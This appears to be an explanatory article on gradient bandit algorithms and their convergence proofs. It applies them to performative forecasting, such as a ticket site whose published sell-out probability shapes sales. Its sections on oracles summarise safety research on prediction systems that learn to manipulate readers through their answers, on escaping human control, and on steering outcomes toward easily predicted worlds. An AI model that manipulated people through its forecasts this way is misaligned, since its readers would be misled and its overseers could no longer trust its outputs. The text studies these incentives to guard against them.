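# Global convergence of gradient bandit algorithms, and whether single forecasts learn to influence their own outcomes

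## What is a gradient bandit algorithm?

A gradient bandit algorithm learns by trial and error which of several options gives the highest average reward. It stores one number per option, converts the numbers into probabilities, picks an option at random with those probabilities, and then adjusts the numbers according to the reward. A high reward makes the same option more likely next time. The algorithm is the simplest of the policy gradient methods, which shift the probabilities of a system's choices in whatever direction raises its expected reward. Companies use policy gradient methods on a much larger scale to fine-tune language models.

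### The bandit problem

"One-armed bandit" is old slang for a slot machine. In the bandit problem, a player faces K such machines, each with its own lever, or arm. In every round, the player pulls one arm and receives a payoff drawn at random from that arm's probability distribution, which stays the same throughout. The player does not know the distributions and sees only the payoff from the chosen arm.

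Someone choosing among three lunch places near a new job has roughly this problem. Suppose she scores every meal between 0 and 1. The scores vary from day to day, but over many visits the places would average 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. These averages are the mean payoffs of the three arms. The gap of an arm, written Δ, is the best mean payoff minus the arm's own, so the second place has a gap of 0.1 and the third a gap of 0.5. "The gap" of a problem, with no arm named, usually means the smallest nonzero gap, here 0.1, because that difference takes longest to detect.

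Regret is the expected sum of the gaps of the arms chosen over a run, as defined by Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*. If she eats ten times at the middling place and twice at the bad one, she loses 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points compared with always going to the best. The luck of individual meals does not affect this total. If a learner goes back to the bad place once a week forever, regret grows in proportion to time. A good learner makes such visits less and less often.

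She can only find out which place is best by eating at them. If her first meal at the best place is poor and she never returns, she will settle for 0.7 without learning what she missed. If she keeps trying all three to be safe, she will have many bad lunches. Every bandit algorithm is a way of handling this trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

### The softmax policy and its update

The number that a gradient bandit algorithm stores for arm a is its logit, θ(a). A formula named softmax turns the logits into choice probabilities:

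π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over all K arms.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Equal logits give equal probabilities, and an arm whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Finite logits never give a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

After each round the algorithm changes every logit. If it chose arm a and received payoff R, then

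θ(a) rises by η(1 − π(a))R, and

θ(b) falls by ηπ(b)R, for every other arm b.

Here η is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the step size. If the payoff is negative, all the signs flip. The changes to the logits sum to zero, because 1 − π(a) is the total probability of the other arms. Logits that start at zero therefore always sum to zero. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) uses this fact, among others, to bound the regret.

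Suppose two arms have equal logits of 0, so each has probability 0.5, and η = 0.1. If the algorithm picks arm 1 and receives a payoff of 1, arm 1's logit rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, arm 2's falls by the same amount, and arm 1's probability rises to about 0.525.

If arm 1 already has probability 0.99, the same choice and payoff raise its logit by only 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001, and its probability hardly changes. Each success adds less to the logit as the policy nears certainty. Even if arm 1 were chosen every round with a payoff of 1, starting from 0.5, its probability would take about 510 rounds to reach 0.99 and about 5,000 to reach 0.999.

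If arm 2 comes up while its probability is 0.01, and it also pays 1, its logit jumps by 0.099, which is 99 times as far as arm 1's logit jumps when arm 1 comes up. But arm 2 comes up 99 times less often, so if both arms always paid 1, the two effects would cancel on average and the policy would not drift toward either arm. If arm 2 instead pays 0.8 on average, arm 1's logit gains about 0.0002 per round on average. If the two arms were equally likely, the same difference in payoff would move it about 25 times as fast.

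### Why this is gradient ascent

The update doesn't compare the payoff with anything, so any positive payoff makes the chosen arm more likely, even if it is the worst arm. If the new employee followed the rule with η = 0.1 and their first meal, at the bad place, had a payoff of 0.3, that place's logit would go up by 0.02.

The bad place's logit falls on average over the three possible choices. A meal at the best place would have lowered it by about 0.027, and a meal at the middling one by about 0.023. Each of the three choices has probability one third, so the average drop is 0.01 per round.

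A few lines show that this holds in general. Write r(a) for the mean payoff of arm a and V for the expected payoff of the current policy, V = Σ π(b)r(b). Gradient ascent would move each logit in proportion to its effect on V. Raising θ(a) increases π(a) at a rate of π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at a rate of π(a)π(b), so

∂V/∂θ(a) = π(a)(1 − π(a))r(a) − Σ π(a)π(b)r(b) = π(a)(r(a) − V), with the sum over the arms other than a.

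The learner cannot compute this gradient because it does not know the mean payoffs, but it follows the gradient on average. With probability π(a), it picks arm a and adds η(1 − π(a))R to θ(a), where R averages r(a). For each other arm b, it picks b with probability π(b) and subtracts ηπ(a)R from θ(a), where R averages r(b). Weighting these updates by their probabilities and adding them up gives η times the expression above. This is called stochastic gradient ascent on expected payoff because each step is noisy and may point the wrong way, but the average step is the true gradient times the learning rate.

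The formula π(a)(r(a) − V) also shows that an arm's logit rises on average when its mean reward is above V, the policy's current mean reward, even if it is not the best arm. With the three lunch places equally likely, V is 0.6, so the logit of the middle place (0.7) rises at first along with that of the best one. It starts to fall only once V has passed 0.7. With two arms, the worse arm's logit falls from the start, because V always lies between the two mean rewards. The case of three or more arms is much harder, for this reason among others, and Lattimore (2026) remarks in a companion paper, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, that only the two-armed case is properly understood.

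### Where the algorithm comes from

The computer scientist Ronald Williams introduced the general method as REINFORCE. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) spells out the acronym as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate. The offset reinforcement is the payoff minus a baseline, a number that must not depend on which choice the learner made. The characteristic eligibility is the derivative of the log probability of that choice. For a softmax policy, this derivative is 1 − π(a) for the logit of the chosen arm a and −π(b) for the logit of each other arm b, so the gradient bandit update is REINFORCE with a baseline of zero.

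Williams studied networks of units that receive an input and produce a random output, and the bandit is the special case with no input. He proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected payoff whatever the baseline, assuming that the payoff for a given choice keeps the same distribution over time. He gave one version of the algorithm for tasks in which the payoff depends only on the latest choice, as in the bandit, and another for tasks in which one payoff arrives after a whole sequence of choices. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradient bandit algorithm as what REINFORCE becomes when decisions matter for only one step.

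The term "gradient bandit algorithm" and the form used in recent theory come from section 2.8 of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adopts that form and stresses how few components it has. Standard bandit algorithms are designed to explore. Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, larger for arms the learner has tried less, so that the learner eventually returns to neglected arms. Thompson sampling maintains a probability distribution over what each arm might pay and draws from it.

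The gradient bandit has no such bonus, and it does not estimate each arm's average reward or count how often it has tried each arm. All its exploration comes from the randomness of the softmax policy, and that randomness shrinks as one arm becomes much more probable than the others. The size of each step depends on the current probabilities, so the algorithm's state depends on the order in which rewards arrived, and this is part of what makes it hard to analyse. It is practical for large neural networks because they are already trained with gradient steps, whereas bonuses and posterior distributions are difficult to compute for them.

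### Stationary points, and why they are not enough

One worry is that the algorithm could settle on a bad arm and stay there, and classical theory does little to rule this out. If the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, standard results guarantee that REINFORCE converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That guarantee is useful in many optimisation problems, but it is almost worthless here.

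If a policy puts all its probability on one arm, c, then V = r(c). The gradient π(a)(r(a) − V) is zero for arm c because r(c) = V, and it is zero for every other arm because π(a) = 0. This holds for any c, so a policy that eats at the 0.3 place every day is as stationary as one that eats at the 0.8 place. A proof that the algorithm converges to a stationary point therefore doesn't show which of the K arms it ends on.

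A softmax policy with finite logits never puts all its probability on one arm. Every arm keeps some probability, so the gradient can be zero only if all the arms have the same expected reward. As Agarwal and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, reaching the optimal policy requires sending the parameters to infinity. Unfortunately, the parameters can also go to infinity towards a policy that always picks a worse arm, and the gradient shrinks towards zero in that case too.

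Suppose the lunch policy has drifted to a probability of 0.98 for the middling place and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient for the best place's logit is then 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.697), or about 0.001, against 0.067 when the three places were equally likely. Learning would seem nearly finished to anyone judging by the size of the gradient. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe the general effect: a softmax policy becomes nearly insensitive to changes in its parameters when one option has almost all the probability. They also note that earlier work on policy gradient methods offered almost no guarantees about the quality of the stationary points these methods were shown to reach. Mei, Zhong and colleagues make this complaint about bandits, and they fault the textbook for asserting "robust convergence properties" without a rigorous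 argument.

Williams expected his algorithm to fail sometimes, as a simpler two-action relative called the linear reward-inaction automaton does. The automaton adjusts the probability of an action directly instead of through a logit. With probability 1 it settles on a single action, and although it moves towards the better action on average, there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one. Williams compared it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which will sometimes end at the left barrier even when it drifts to the right. He conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms in general carry a risk of this kind, "typically comfortably small".

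The conjecture was too pessimistic for the softmax bandit. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for small constant learning rates, the probability of the best arm tends to 1 almost surely, meaning with probability 1 over the randomness of choices and payoffs. *Small steps no more* extends the result to any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same mean payoff. Converging to the best arm, rather than just to some arm, is called global convergence. It doesn't guarantee how quickly the algorithm converges.

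A bandit's arms can be forecasts, such as "this bank will fail with probability 70%", and the payoff can be a score for accuracy once the outcome is known. Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. For example, depositors who read that their bank will probably fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If a gradient bandit algorithm learns which forecast to publish, does the best arm depend on how the forecast affects the event, and will training find that arm?

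## How can a single forecast be treated as a bandit arm?

Suppose a ticket site publishes the probability that each Friday's concert at a certain hall will sell out. An algorithm picks the probability from six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Fans who see a high probability hurry to buy, so the forecast affects the sales it predicts.

Each number on the menu can be an arm. In every round the softmax policy draws a forecast p, and the site publishes it. The concert then sells out with probability f(p), where the influence function f gives the probability of a sellout for each forecast the site might publish. After the concert, the algorithm receives a payoff that depends on p and on the outcome y, which is 1 if the concert sold out and 0 otherwise. It then updates its logits using the same rule as in the example of the employee choosing lunch.

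The payoff in this example is 1 − (p − y)², a version of the score that G. W. Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the concert sells out and 0.36 if it does not. If the event has a fixed probability q, averaging over the two outcomes gives

mean payoff = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting p when the true probability is q. The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the event, which is largest when q is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster without influence on the outcome can reduce only the penalty, so it does best by reporting q. A payoff under which reporting the true probability is best is called a proper scoring rule. Most work on scoring rules takes the lack of influence for granted. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*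 (2025) points out that McCarthy listed it as an explicit assumption in 1956.

Once the forecast affects the event, q becomes f(p), and the mean payoff of arm p is

r(p) = 1 − (p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecast now appears in both terms. An arm can have a higher payoff because its forecast is closer to the probability it brings about, or because the forecast makes the event easier to predict. The algorithm receives only the payoff, so it cannot distinguish these two causes.

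### Six forecasts for a concert

Let f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0 leaves the concert a 30% chance of selling out, and a forecast of 1 raises the chance to 80%. Multiplying out the formula for r(p) gives 1 − f(p) + 2p·f(p) − p², and putting in this f gives

r(p) = 1 − 0.3 − 0.5p + 0.6p + p² − p² = 0.7 + 0.1p.

The squared terms cancel because the slope of f is exactly one half, so the mean payoff rises linearly up to the highest available forecast.

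| Forecast p | Chance of selling out f(p) | Penalty (p − f(p))² | Variance f(p)(1 − f(p)) | Mean payoff r(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The forecast 0.6 is the only self-fulfilling one. If the site announces 60%, the concert sells out 60% of the time. But its mean payoff is only 0.76, while the forecast 1.0 has a mean payoff of 0.80. That makes 1.0 the influence-optimal forecast, the one with the highest mean payoff when its effect on the event counts. When the site announces 100%, the concert sells out 80% of the time. Compared with 0.6, the forecast 1.0 loses 0.04 by overstating the chance of a sell-out and gains 0.08 because the outcome is less uncertain.

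A gradient bandit algorithm with this menu should end on 1.0. The payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their means never change, and all six means differ, so the convergence theorem that Mei and colleagues proved in *Small steps no more* applies for any constant learning rate. The theorem covers bandits in general, and applying it to forecasts is a short inference. The algorithm doesn't need any information about fans reading forecasts, only a higher average payoff for 1.0 than for the other arms. Convergence could be slow, because the average payoffs of 1.0 and 0.8 differ by only 0.02, while the payoff of arm 1.0 at a single concert is either 1 or 0.

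### Where the concern came from

Safety researchers raised the problem before anyone connected it with bandits. They use "oracle" to mean an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argued that an oracle can still affect the world through its answers, and that most oracles would have an incentive to manipulate the people who read those answers.

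One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposed designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, already resembles a bandit. It picks one answer from a finite list, receives a reward once the outcome is known, and does not optimize for anything later. In their example, the oracle picks a company from a list and receives a reward of 1 if that company's stock performs best over the following week and 0 if it performs worst. The short list is meant to exclude any answer that would let the oracle escape human control. It can still include self-fulfilling answers, and they warn that the worst questions for this design are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

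*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into mainstream machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper defines two kinds of model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own use produces, with those data held fixed, so retraining on them would leave it unchanged. For a single published probability scored by a strictly proper rule (one under which only the true probability gets the best expected score), the stable forecasts are exactly the self-fulfilling ones, and the performatively optimal forecast is the influence-optimal one.

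An influence-optimal forecast can exist even when no forecast is self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues describe an event that never happens if the forecast is one half or more and always happens if it is less. No forecast comes true, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The performative optimum is one half, because every other forecast has a larger error. When there are finitely many forecasts to choose from, at least one is always influence-optimal, whether or not any can come true.

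### What the mapping assumes

Perdomo and colleagues remark that any performative prediction problem can be recast as a bandit or reinforcement learning problem. But the convergence theorem covers a narrow case, the gradient bandit, and a forecaster has to meet several conditions to fit it.

The algorithm must choose from a finite set of forecasts. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats every possible setting of a predictive model as an arm. This gives infinitely many arms, so the paper has to assume that similar models have similar effects. A set of six or a hundred probabilities avoids this assumption, but the algorithm can then find only the forecasts in that set.

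Each arm's mean payoff must also stay the same throughout training. If fans learn over the season that the site exaggerates, f flattens and the earlier payoffs are no longer accurate. The standard setting of performative prediction rules this out by definition. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the environment in this setting has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. The paper therefore places the setting closer to a bandit than to a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which actions change the situation that later actions face. The concerts must also be alike, so that the algorithm can try several forecasts on what is in effect the same question.

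Each payoff must be credited to a single decision. If Friday's forecast also affected next month's sales, and the algorithm earned credit for those, the problem would no longer be a bandit. Armstrong and O'Rourke impose the same condition on their low-bandwidth oracle for safety, because a series of harmless answers might be dangerous together.

Finally, the site must publish the forecast before the event, and the payoff must come from that event. If the algorithm trains on last year's concerts, its forecasts can't change who bought tickets, and a forecast of 1.0 has no advantage. The arithmetic above assumes that the payoff includes the forecast's influence, but whether real training ever supplies such a payoff is a separate question.

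Even where all this holds, the bandit view discards information. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a forecaster learns more from a round than its own payoff. After a concert, the site can work out what any other forecast would have scored on the same outcome. Suppose it has published 0.6 many times, with an average score of 0.76. On those same concerts, 0.8 would have averaged 0.72. But if the site had published 0.8, fans would have seen a different number, and the average would have been 0.78. A learner that always compares forecasts on outcomes already shaped by 0.6 finds nothing better and stays there. A gradient bandit algorithm updates only on the payoff each forecast received when it was published, so the payoffs include the forecast's influence on the outcome.

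Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm learns how outcomes shift from one deployed model to another, then uses the known scoring formula to rule out poor models without trying them. It has to explore less when predictions affect outcomes more weakly, whereas a gradient bandit has to explore its menu of forecasts even when f is flat, meaning the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

### When the influence is weak

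Most published forecasts move events much less than this ticket site does. Let f(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p, so that going from a forecast of 0 to a forecast of 1 raises the chance of selling out only from 30% to 40%. Then

r(p) = 0.7 + 0.5p − 0.8p²,

which peaks at p = 0.5/1.6 = 0.3125. The self-fulfilling forecast is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.333. The influence-optimal forecast is now slightly too low, because the event is unlikely to begin with and talking it down makes it easier to predict. The concert sells out about 33.1% of the time after an announcement of 31.25%.

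The optimal forecast has an expected reward of 0.77813, only about 0.00035 more than the self-fulfilling forecast's 0.77778. The difference was 0.04 in the strong-influence example. If the menu listed every whole percentage, the best arm would be 0.31, and it would beat 0.32 by about 0.00004. On the original menu of six, the best arm would be 0.4, which is also the closest to the self-fulfilling forecast, so the effect would not be visible at all.

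Perdomo and colleagues model the same situation as a biased coin, measuring forecasts by their distance from one half. If the event's probability is μ away from one half when the forecast is one half, and f has slope ε, the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) away and the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) away. With μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, these distances are 0.1875 and about 0.167, which again give forecasts of 0.3125 and about 0.333. The two concert examples differ so much because the optimum moves to the end of the scale as ε approaches one half, which is the slope in the first example. For small slopes, the extra payoff is roughly proportional to ε², so halving a weak influence cuts the incentive to about a quarter.

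### Why a proper score does not guarantee a self-fulfilling forecast

Replacing the Brier payoff with another strictly proper score does not, in general, make the self-fulfilling forecast the best arm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any such rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence function whose only self-fulfilling forecast is p*, yet some other forecast scores higher. The slope of this function stays below 1, so the outcome's probability changes by less than the forecast does.

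If every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p, no forecast is penalized for inaccuracy, and forecasts closer to 0 or 1 earn more because they make the outcome more certain. Under the Brier payoff, 0.6 earns 0.76 on average and 1.0 earns 1. If f instead lies slightly closer to 0.6, with f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, only 0.6 comes true exactly. A forecast of 1.0 still earns 0.96 on average, because a small change in f makes only a small change in the payoffs.

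With the Brier payoff a little calculus shows how large the error is. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of r there is zero, and rearranging gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. In the weak-influence example, the right side is 0.1 × (0.3125 − 0.5) = −0.01875, which is exactly how far the forecast falls short of the resulting probability. The best forecast is self-fulfilling only if it happens to be one half or if f happens to be flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the general version: if nature draws f at random from a sufficiently smooth family, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly inside the range is both optimal and self-fulfilling.

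For the Brier payoff and a yes-or-no event, the error of the best forecast is at most L × |p − 1/2|, where L is the steepest slope of f, so it never exceeds L/2. For the ticket site's first influence function, L is 0.5 and the limit at p = 1 is 0.25; the actual error is 0.2. When L is below 1, the distance between the best forecast and the self-fulfilling one is at most L/(1 − L) × |p − 1/2|. Both bounds hold with equality in the weak-influence example.

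The logarithmic score behaves similarly but penalizes certainty more heavily. It equals log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not, and its negative is the loss developers use to train large language models. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the best forecast is about 0.82, and the concert then sells out 71% of the time. A forecast of 1.0 would score negative infinity if even one ticket went unsold. Convergence theorems that assume bounded rewards do not cover such scores, so a bandit algorithm using the logarithmic score would need a menu of forecasts that excludes 0 and 1.

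For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer who knows a maximum slope for f can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error of the best forecast below any limit. In their construction, the penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with p, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this exponential unevenness. If f may have a slope of up to 0.5 and the permitted error is 0.01, the penalty for a small misreport near two thirds has to be about 4,000 times the penalty for the same misreport near one half. With three or more outcomes the approach fails, because some error remains under every proper rule. When the influence is weak, this error is at least proportional to its strength.

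In simulations with five possible outcomes, they drew 1,000 random linear influence functions and found the best Brier forecast for the 948 runs that finished in time. The average straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of the runs it was more than 0.138. Random linear functions are a crude model of how people react to a forecast, and many of these had strong effects, so we can infer little from these results about any particular real forecast.

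All these results concern an expert who already knows f and reports whatever maximises the expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues don't show that a learner who starts without knowing f would find that report. The bandit theorem does show this, but only when the learner chooses from a finite set of reports and repeatedly faces similar questions.

Other researchers have changed what the forecaster is asked instead of how it is scored. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* considers forecasts that give the probability of the event under each action that might follow. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) combines conditional forecasts with zero-sum competition between forecasters, which makes honest answers optimal in theory, but its experiments cover only a toy environment.

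### When several forecasts would come true

Depositors have a stronger reason to follow the crowd in a bank run than fans do when deciding whether to attend a concert, so several forecasts of a run can be self-fulfilling at once. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an influence function for a newspaper's forecast of a run under which 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling. The expected Brier payoff is 0.76 for 0.6 and 0.91 for both 0.1 and 0.9. An algorithm that could publish only self-fulfilling forecasts would therefore have no reason to prefer 0.1, which makes a run unlikely, to 0.9, which makes one likely. If the algorithm may publish any forecast, the best choice is 1.0. The run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected payoff is 0.946, higher than for any of the self-fulfilling forecasts.

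In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries about a forecaster's freedom to choose among self-consistent answers rather than its influence, since people consult forecasters because they want the answer to influence them. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 true, and the same holds for 0.8 and 0.9. Whichever number the oracle picks, it makes a decision about her company that the question did not ask it to make. Heitzig argues that a capable system could learn to exploit this freedom, for example by favouring worlds that are easier to predict.

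The proposed remedy is to report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. A reader may narrow the set down to some part of it and act on that part. Heitzig asks for the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers doing so. The Knaster-Tarski theorem about ordered collections guarantees that this set exists. If the forecast has no influence, the set shrinks to the ordinary single probability.

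When the answer has to be an interval, the rule is simple if two mild conditions hold. The function f must be continuous and never decrease, and the reaction to a range of values must never be more extreme than the reactions to its individual values. One end of the interval is then the probability of the event when the oracle gives no answer. The other is the self-fulfilling forecast reached by announcing that probability, then announcing the probability that results, and so on. If a concert sells out half the time without a forecast, repeatedly applying the ticket site's first influence function to 0.5 gives 0.55, then 0.575, and eventually approaches 0.6, so the site would report "between 50% and 60%".

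The argument is persuasive for a system that must give a self-consistent answer, but it doesn't cover a forecaster that learns from its payoff. The ticket site has only one self-fulfilling forecast, so it can't choose among self-consistent answers, but the best arm is still 1.0. Removing that choice helps only if something other than the payoff determines what the site publishes.

Heitzig's design meets that condition. A network estimates how people would react to each possible report, a separate search applies the rule, and the network receives no training signal through the search's selection. The design follows *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which also separates the part that predicts from the part that decides what to release. Unlike a bandit algorithm, the network must estimate reactions to reports that nobody has published,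 although only published reports receive outcomes it can learn from. Heitzig lists how to make those estimates as an open question.

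## Why does the softmax update end on the best arm?

In one round, the softmax update changes the logit of arm a by ηπ(a)(r(a) − V) on average, where V is the mean payoff of the current policy. The best arm's logit rises on average in every round, for any policy and any learning rate, because every arm has some probability and so V is below the best arm's mean payoff.

The best arm's logit never falls on average, but that alone doesn't prove that the best arm wins in the end. Mei and colleagues give the example of a random walk that goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. It never falls on average either, yet it sooner or later drops below any given level. There is a theorem that a process which never falls on average must settle down if it has a ceiling, but a logit has no ceiling.

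A run can fail without the best arm's logit falling very far. If a few unlucky lunches make the employee unlikely to choose the best place, the average rise in its logit becomes tiny. If that logit stops moving while the middling place's grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best place tends to 0, and the employee may never eat there again. A proof has to show that this happens with probability zero.

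### What if one arm comes up forever?

Suppose two arms have logits that start at 0. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1. Arm 2 would give 2, but by bad luck the algorithm keeps drawing arm 1. Let p be the probability of drawing arm 2, and let D be arm 1's logit minus arm 2's.

In each round arm 1's logit rises by ηp and arm 2's falls by ηp, so D rises by 2ηp. The odds in favour of arm 1, (1 − p)/p, are equal to exp(D). A small rise of 2ηp in D multiplies these odds by about 1 + 2ηp, which adds about 2η(1 − p) to them. Once p is small, that is nearly 2η per round. After t rounds the odds are therefore about 2ηt, and

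p ≈ 1/(2ηt).

With η = 0.1 this agrees with the round counts in the first example of the update.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, so the sum of arm 2's probabilities is too. This also follows without approximation. D rises by exactly 2ηp in each round, so the sum of the p's so far is D/(2η). If that sum stayed bounded, D would too. But then p would stay above some positive number, and the sum would grow without limit.

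The sum matters because of the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result about sequences of events whose probabilities may depend on what has happened so far. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events occur if their probabilities add up to infinity, and only finitely many occur if the sum is finite. So the chance that the algorithm draws arm 1 forever is zero.

If p halved after every round, starting from one half, the sum would be 1, and there would be a 29% chance that arm 2 never came up. Natural policy gradient, a related algorithm with more aggressive steps, shrinks p at roughly that speed and can get stuck on one arm. The softmax update shrinks p more slowly because its step for the chosen arm includes the factor 1 − π(a). *Small steps no more* cites an earlier theorem that gives the same 1/t limit for any number of arms, even if someone forces the algorithm to draw one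 bad arm forever.

A version of this brake allows for noise. Lattimore shows that, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of at most one half, the logit of any given arm stays above −ln(n/δ) over n rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the floor is about −18.4. An arm's logit loses at most about ηπ(a) per round on average, and π(a) is at most exp(θ(a)), so the lower the logit, the more slowly it falls.

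This argument applies to bad arms as much as to good ones. It shows that the algorithm keeps exploring a little, and the rest of the proof has to connect that exploration to the payoffs.

### Small learning rates: why the usual analysis breaks down

The usual way to analyse gradient ascent is to ask how much V rises in a single step. If V were a straight-line function of the logits, it would rise by η‖∇V‖² on average, where ‖∇V‖ is the length of the gradient. But V is curved, so a long step can overshoot, and random steps can be long even when their average is short. Putting in the largest possible curvature and the largest possible random steps gives

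average rise in V ≥ η‖∇V‖² − (5/2)R²η²,

where R is the largest size a payoff can have. The first term is the progress, and the second is an allowance for noise.

Near a single-arm policy, the progress shrinks toward zero with the gradient, but the allowance for noise stays the same. For the earlier lunch policy, which picks the middling place with probability 0.98, and η = 0.1, the progress is about 0.0000025 and the allowance is 0.025, ten thousand times as much. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that V is falling.

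The classical remedy is to shrink η during training, for instance in proportion to 1/√t, because η² then shrinks faster than η. But the smaller steps slow learning, and this method guarantees convergence only to a stationary point.

Mei and colleagues kept η constant and improved the bound instead. The earlier bound's allowance for noise is far too pessimistic near a single-arm policy, because both quantities in it get smaller there.

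One of them is the curvature, which is never more than 3‖∇V‖, a bound they took from earlier work on exact gradients. So where V is nearly flat, its slope hardly changes either. With random steps, the gradient might be much larger partway through a step than at its start, but they show that this can't happen if η is below 2/(9R).

This alone is not enough, because the noise term still exceeds the progress once the gradient is small enough. The noise term is now proportional to ‖∇V‖, but the progress is proportional to ‖∇V‖². If the gradient falls to a hundredth of its size, the noise term also falls to a hundredth, but the progress falls to a ten-thousandth.

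The argument so far leaves out the length of the random steps. In the lunch policy above, the employee goes to the middling place with probability 0.98, and each logit then moves by at most 0.02η. With probability 0.02 she goes somewhere else, and two logits can move by nearly η each. Leaving out the factor η², the squared length of a step therefore averages at most about 0.04 here, compared with the crude bound of 2. In general, the average is at most 4R²(1 − π(k)), where k is the most probable arm.

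They then show that 1 − π(k) can be small or large only together with the gradient. The squared length of the gradient is

‖∇V‖² = Σ π(a)²(r(a) − V)²,

which looks rather like a variance. It is small only if every arm that still has appreciable probability pays close to V. If no two arms have the same mean payoff, only one arm can do so, which means that the policy is close to a single arm. Combining the two steps gives

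average squared step length (without η²) ≤ (8R³K^{3/2}/Δ²) × ‖∇V‖,

where Δ, in this formula, is the smallest difference between any two arms' mean payoffs, whether or not one of them is the best arm.

An inequality like this, in which the noise shrinks with the gradient, is called a strong growth condition. The term comes from supervised learning, where a neural network large enough to fit every training example perfectly has no gradient noise once it does, because each example's gradient is then zero. In the bandit, the payoffs stay just as random, but the softmax formula scales down their effect on the update.

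The noise term is now proportional to ‖∇V‖², like the progress, and the two differ only in their constants:

average rise in V ≥ (η − 20R³K^{3/2}η²/Δ²) × ‖∇V‖².

Setting η = Δ²/(40K^{3/2}R³) makes the bracket equal to η/2. The policy's mean payoff then never falls on average, even with a constant learning rate.

But that η is very small. It is about 0.00005 for the three lunch places, where Δ = 0.1 and R = 1, and about 0.0000007 for the ticket site's menu of six forecasts, where neighbouring arms differ by 0.02. Setting it also requires knowing Δ in advance, and the differences between the arms are most of what the learner is trying to find out.

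### Ruling out a worse arm

V can't exceed the best arm's mean payoff, so the theorem that fails for logits applies to V, and V converges with probability 1. Its average gains must then tend to zero. Each average gain is at least a fixed multiple of ‖∇V‖², so the gradient also tends to zero. The formula for the gradient then implies that each arm's probability tends to 0 unless its mean payoff equals the limit of V. The probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all tend to 0. If no two arms have the same mean payoff, only one can match the limit, and the policy converges to that arm.

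So far, that arm could still be a bad one. Mei and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy ends on some arm i that isn't the best and deriving a contradiction.

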